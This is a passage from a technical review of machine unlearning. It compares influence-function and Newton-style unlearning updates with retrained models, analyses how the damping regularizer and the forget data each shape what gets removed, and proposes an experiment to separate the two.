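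Because the fit is exact, the forget gradient is zero, and so is the inverse-curvature step at every λ. The original weights also fit the retain set perfectly, as do (1, 0), (1, 5) and every other pair that starts with 1. To choose among them, Block and colleagues define the unlearned model as the simplest one that fits the retain set. That model is (1, 0) if "simplest" means having the smallest weights, or (1, 5) if it means staying closest to some earlier model with weights (0, 5).

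The retain data therefore fix the first weight, and the measure of simplicity fixes the second. In ordinary retraining, the starting point determines the second weight instead. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), and from (0, 5) it ends at (1, 5). Language models seldom fit all their training text exactly, so their forget gradients don't vanish, but the data still don't determine the retrained weights along flat directions. A fair comparison therefore needs several models retrained with different random seeds.

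### Models retrained without a chosen property

The most careful recent test of what the data contribute is a November 2026 study by Sindlinger and colleagues. They compared pairs of models, one trained with the sentences that had a chosen property and one without. Both models in a pair started from the same initial weights. The models used the GPT-2 small and medium architectures, with roughly 120 and 350 million weights, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To ensure that the removed sentences mattered, the researchers tested influence functions only on items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong.

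Filtering removed some properties much more completely than others. The largest model's accuracy on words such as "anymore", which need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were harder to remove. The full model answered correctly on 18.8% of 601 facts that the corpus supported well. The filtered model lost nearly half of those correct answers but gained others, so it still scored 15.1%. Some gains occurred because removing a name such as Warsaw also removed a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. An unlearning method that erased every such fact and changed nothing else would therefore not match retraining.

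The examples that influence functions ranked highest often lacked the property, as the earlier figures for reflexives and facts show. Even for words such as "anymore", at most 51% of the ten highest-ranked examples had it. Many of the others were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

For facts from Wikipedia, only 19% of the examples that K-FAC ranked highest mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. Fragments, such as a place name followed by a date, made up 22% and overlapped with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their decision to scale every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text a lot of weight. This processing choice, rather than the training data, may have put the fragments on the list.

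Raising the damping λ from 0.01 to 0.1 while keeping the data fixed improved the average result over the four patterns by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the version of K-FAC. Changing the pattern while keeping λ fixed moved the result by about 50 points.

In these results the data matter far more than λ, but the two values of λ differ only by a factor of ten, and the identity method, which is the limit of infinite damping, did worst. The ranking may also change without much effect on the score. In a small test with 16 pairs of sentences per pattern, a different way of compressing the calculation reordered the training examples considerably, with rank correlations as low as 0.20, but its share of relevant examples was at most six points below the best.

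Sindlinger and colleagues did not edit any weights, so their experiment concerns attribution rather than removal. But they published the models, and one model in each pair could serve as the starting point for an unlearning test and the other as the target.

### Changing the regularizer and the data together

A small removal experiment comes close to separating the effect of the regularizer from that of the data. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the CuReNU paper, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) used two forget sets with the clothing classifier. One was the single class described earlier, and the other was a random 80% of the training images.

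| Method | Random images: accuracy on removed data | Random images: accuracy on retained data | One class: accuracy on removed data | One class: accuracy on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 85.4% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Pseudo-inverse | 9.7% | 9.8% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Damping, λ = 10⁻³ | 8.5% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Cubic regularization | 86.1% | 86.4% | 1.4% | 88.7% |

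With the cubic rule, what the network lost depended on the forget set. The network could still classify random images after they were removed, as a retrained network can, but it failed on a class after that class was removed. With weak damping, the choice of forget set made little difference because the update ruined the network in both cases.

We can roughly estimate the influence of each factor by splitting the variance among the four results for damping and cubic regularization. For accuracy on the removed data, the choice of forget set accounts for about 42% of the variance and the regularizer for 30%. The rest is an interaction, meaning the effect of one depends on the other. For accuracy on the retained data, the regularizer accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance.

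These shares depend heavily on the settings. With a λ near 1, the damped step would probably have been close to the cubic one, and the regularizer's share would have been small. The experiment compares inadequate with adequate regularization, so it can't show whether two reasonable values of λ would remove different things.

Its measures are also narrow. For the random images, the unmodified network's predictions were slightly closer to the retrained network's than the cubic method's were (0.001 against 0.002, where 0 means identical). The good accuracy in the table therefore does not show that the cubic update brought the network closer to the retrained one.

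Mahdavi and colleagues varied the damping and the unevenness of their clients' data separately, and mainly report accuracy. Wang, Deng and colleagues swept λ and used retrained models as the reference, but they tested predictions, not edits. No published study appears to have varied both the regularizer and the data for a language model and compared a broad set of its behaviours with those of retrained models.

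### A decisive experiment

Such an experiment should start with behaviours whose training data are known, such as the grammatical patterns above or TOFU's fictitious authors. It would then have four parts:

1. Keep the forget and retain sets fixed, and compute updates for a wide range of λ, truncation thresholds and clipping limits.
2. Keep the regularizer fixed, and change the sample of forget examples, the behaviour to remove and the retain set, one at a time.
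3. Repeat a selection of these changes in combination, to measure interactions.
4. Test every edited model, and several retrained ones, on the same broad set of behaviours.

A new retain set changes G, so the same λ may let through a different number of directions. Adjusting λ to keep the trace of R the same would be a better way to hold the regularizer fixed. The updates should also be scaled to change the retained outputs equally, since otherwise a small λ could look different only because it gives a longer step. Clipped updates should be compared at their original length as well, because rescaling undoes any clipping that only shortens the update.

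The tests should cover more than the forget set and general knowledge. The side effects above are reasons to include closely related facts, programming, how fluently the model answers questions about the removed subject, and how quickly the behaviour returns after further training. The formula bᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g takes little compute and gives a preliminary estimate of which behaviours λ will affect most.

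Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, provide a suitable measure of the distance from retraining. For behaviours M₁ to M_K, it is

Σw_k|M_k(θ) − M_k(θ_retrain)|

where θ stands for the edited weights, θ_retrain for the retrained ones, and w_k for the importance of each behaviour. They also report every term separately, because two models can have the same total and behave quite differently.

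One experiment shows why results need to be repeated and checked. It tested a method that changes training images along directions computed with a damped inverse, then trains the network briefly on the changed images. One proposed use of the method is to preserve a network's other abilities, but it passed the test for this with one random seed and failed with two others. The published code also computed the changes for processed images but applied them to the raw ones, and its changes to the labels were too small for the computer's number format to register. In a study of λ, an error like this could be mistaken for an effect of the regularizer.

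If the data determine what is removed, edited models should behave most alike when they share a forget set, even if λ differs. If the regularizer does, models edited with the same λ should change in similar ways even when their forget sets differ. Differences no larger than those between two retrained models would not be evidence for either explanation.

The experiment takes a manageable amount of compute for small models. Sindlinger and colleagues needed about 1,730 GPU-hours for all their experiments, including failed runs. The knowledge tested by WMDP is a harder case because nobody can train the reference model, which would never have learned the material. The experiment could still measure how much the regularizer changes the outcome, but not which outcome is closest to the reference model.
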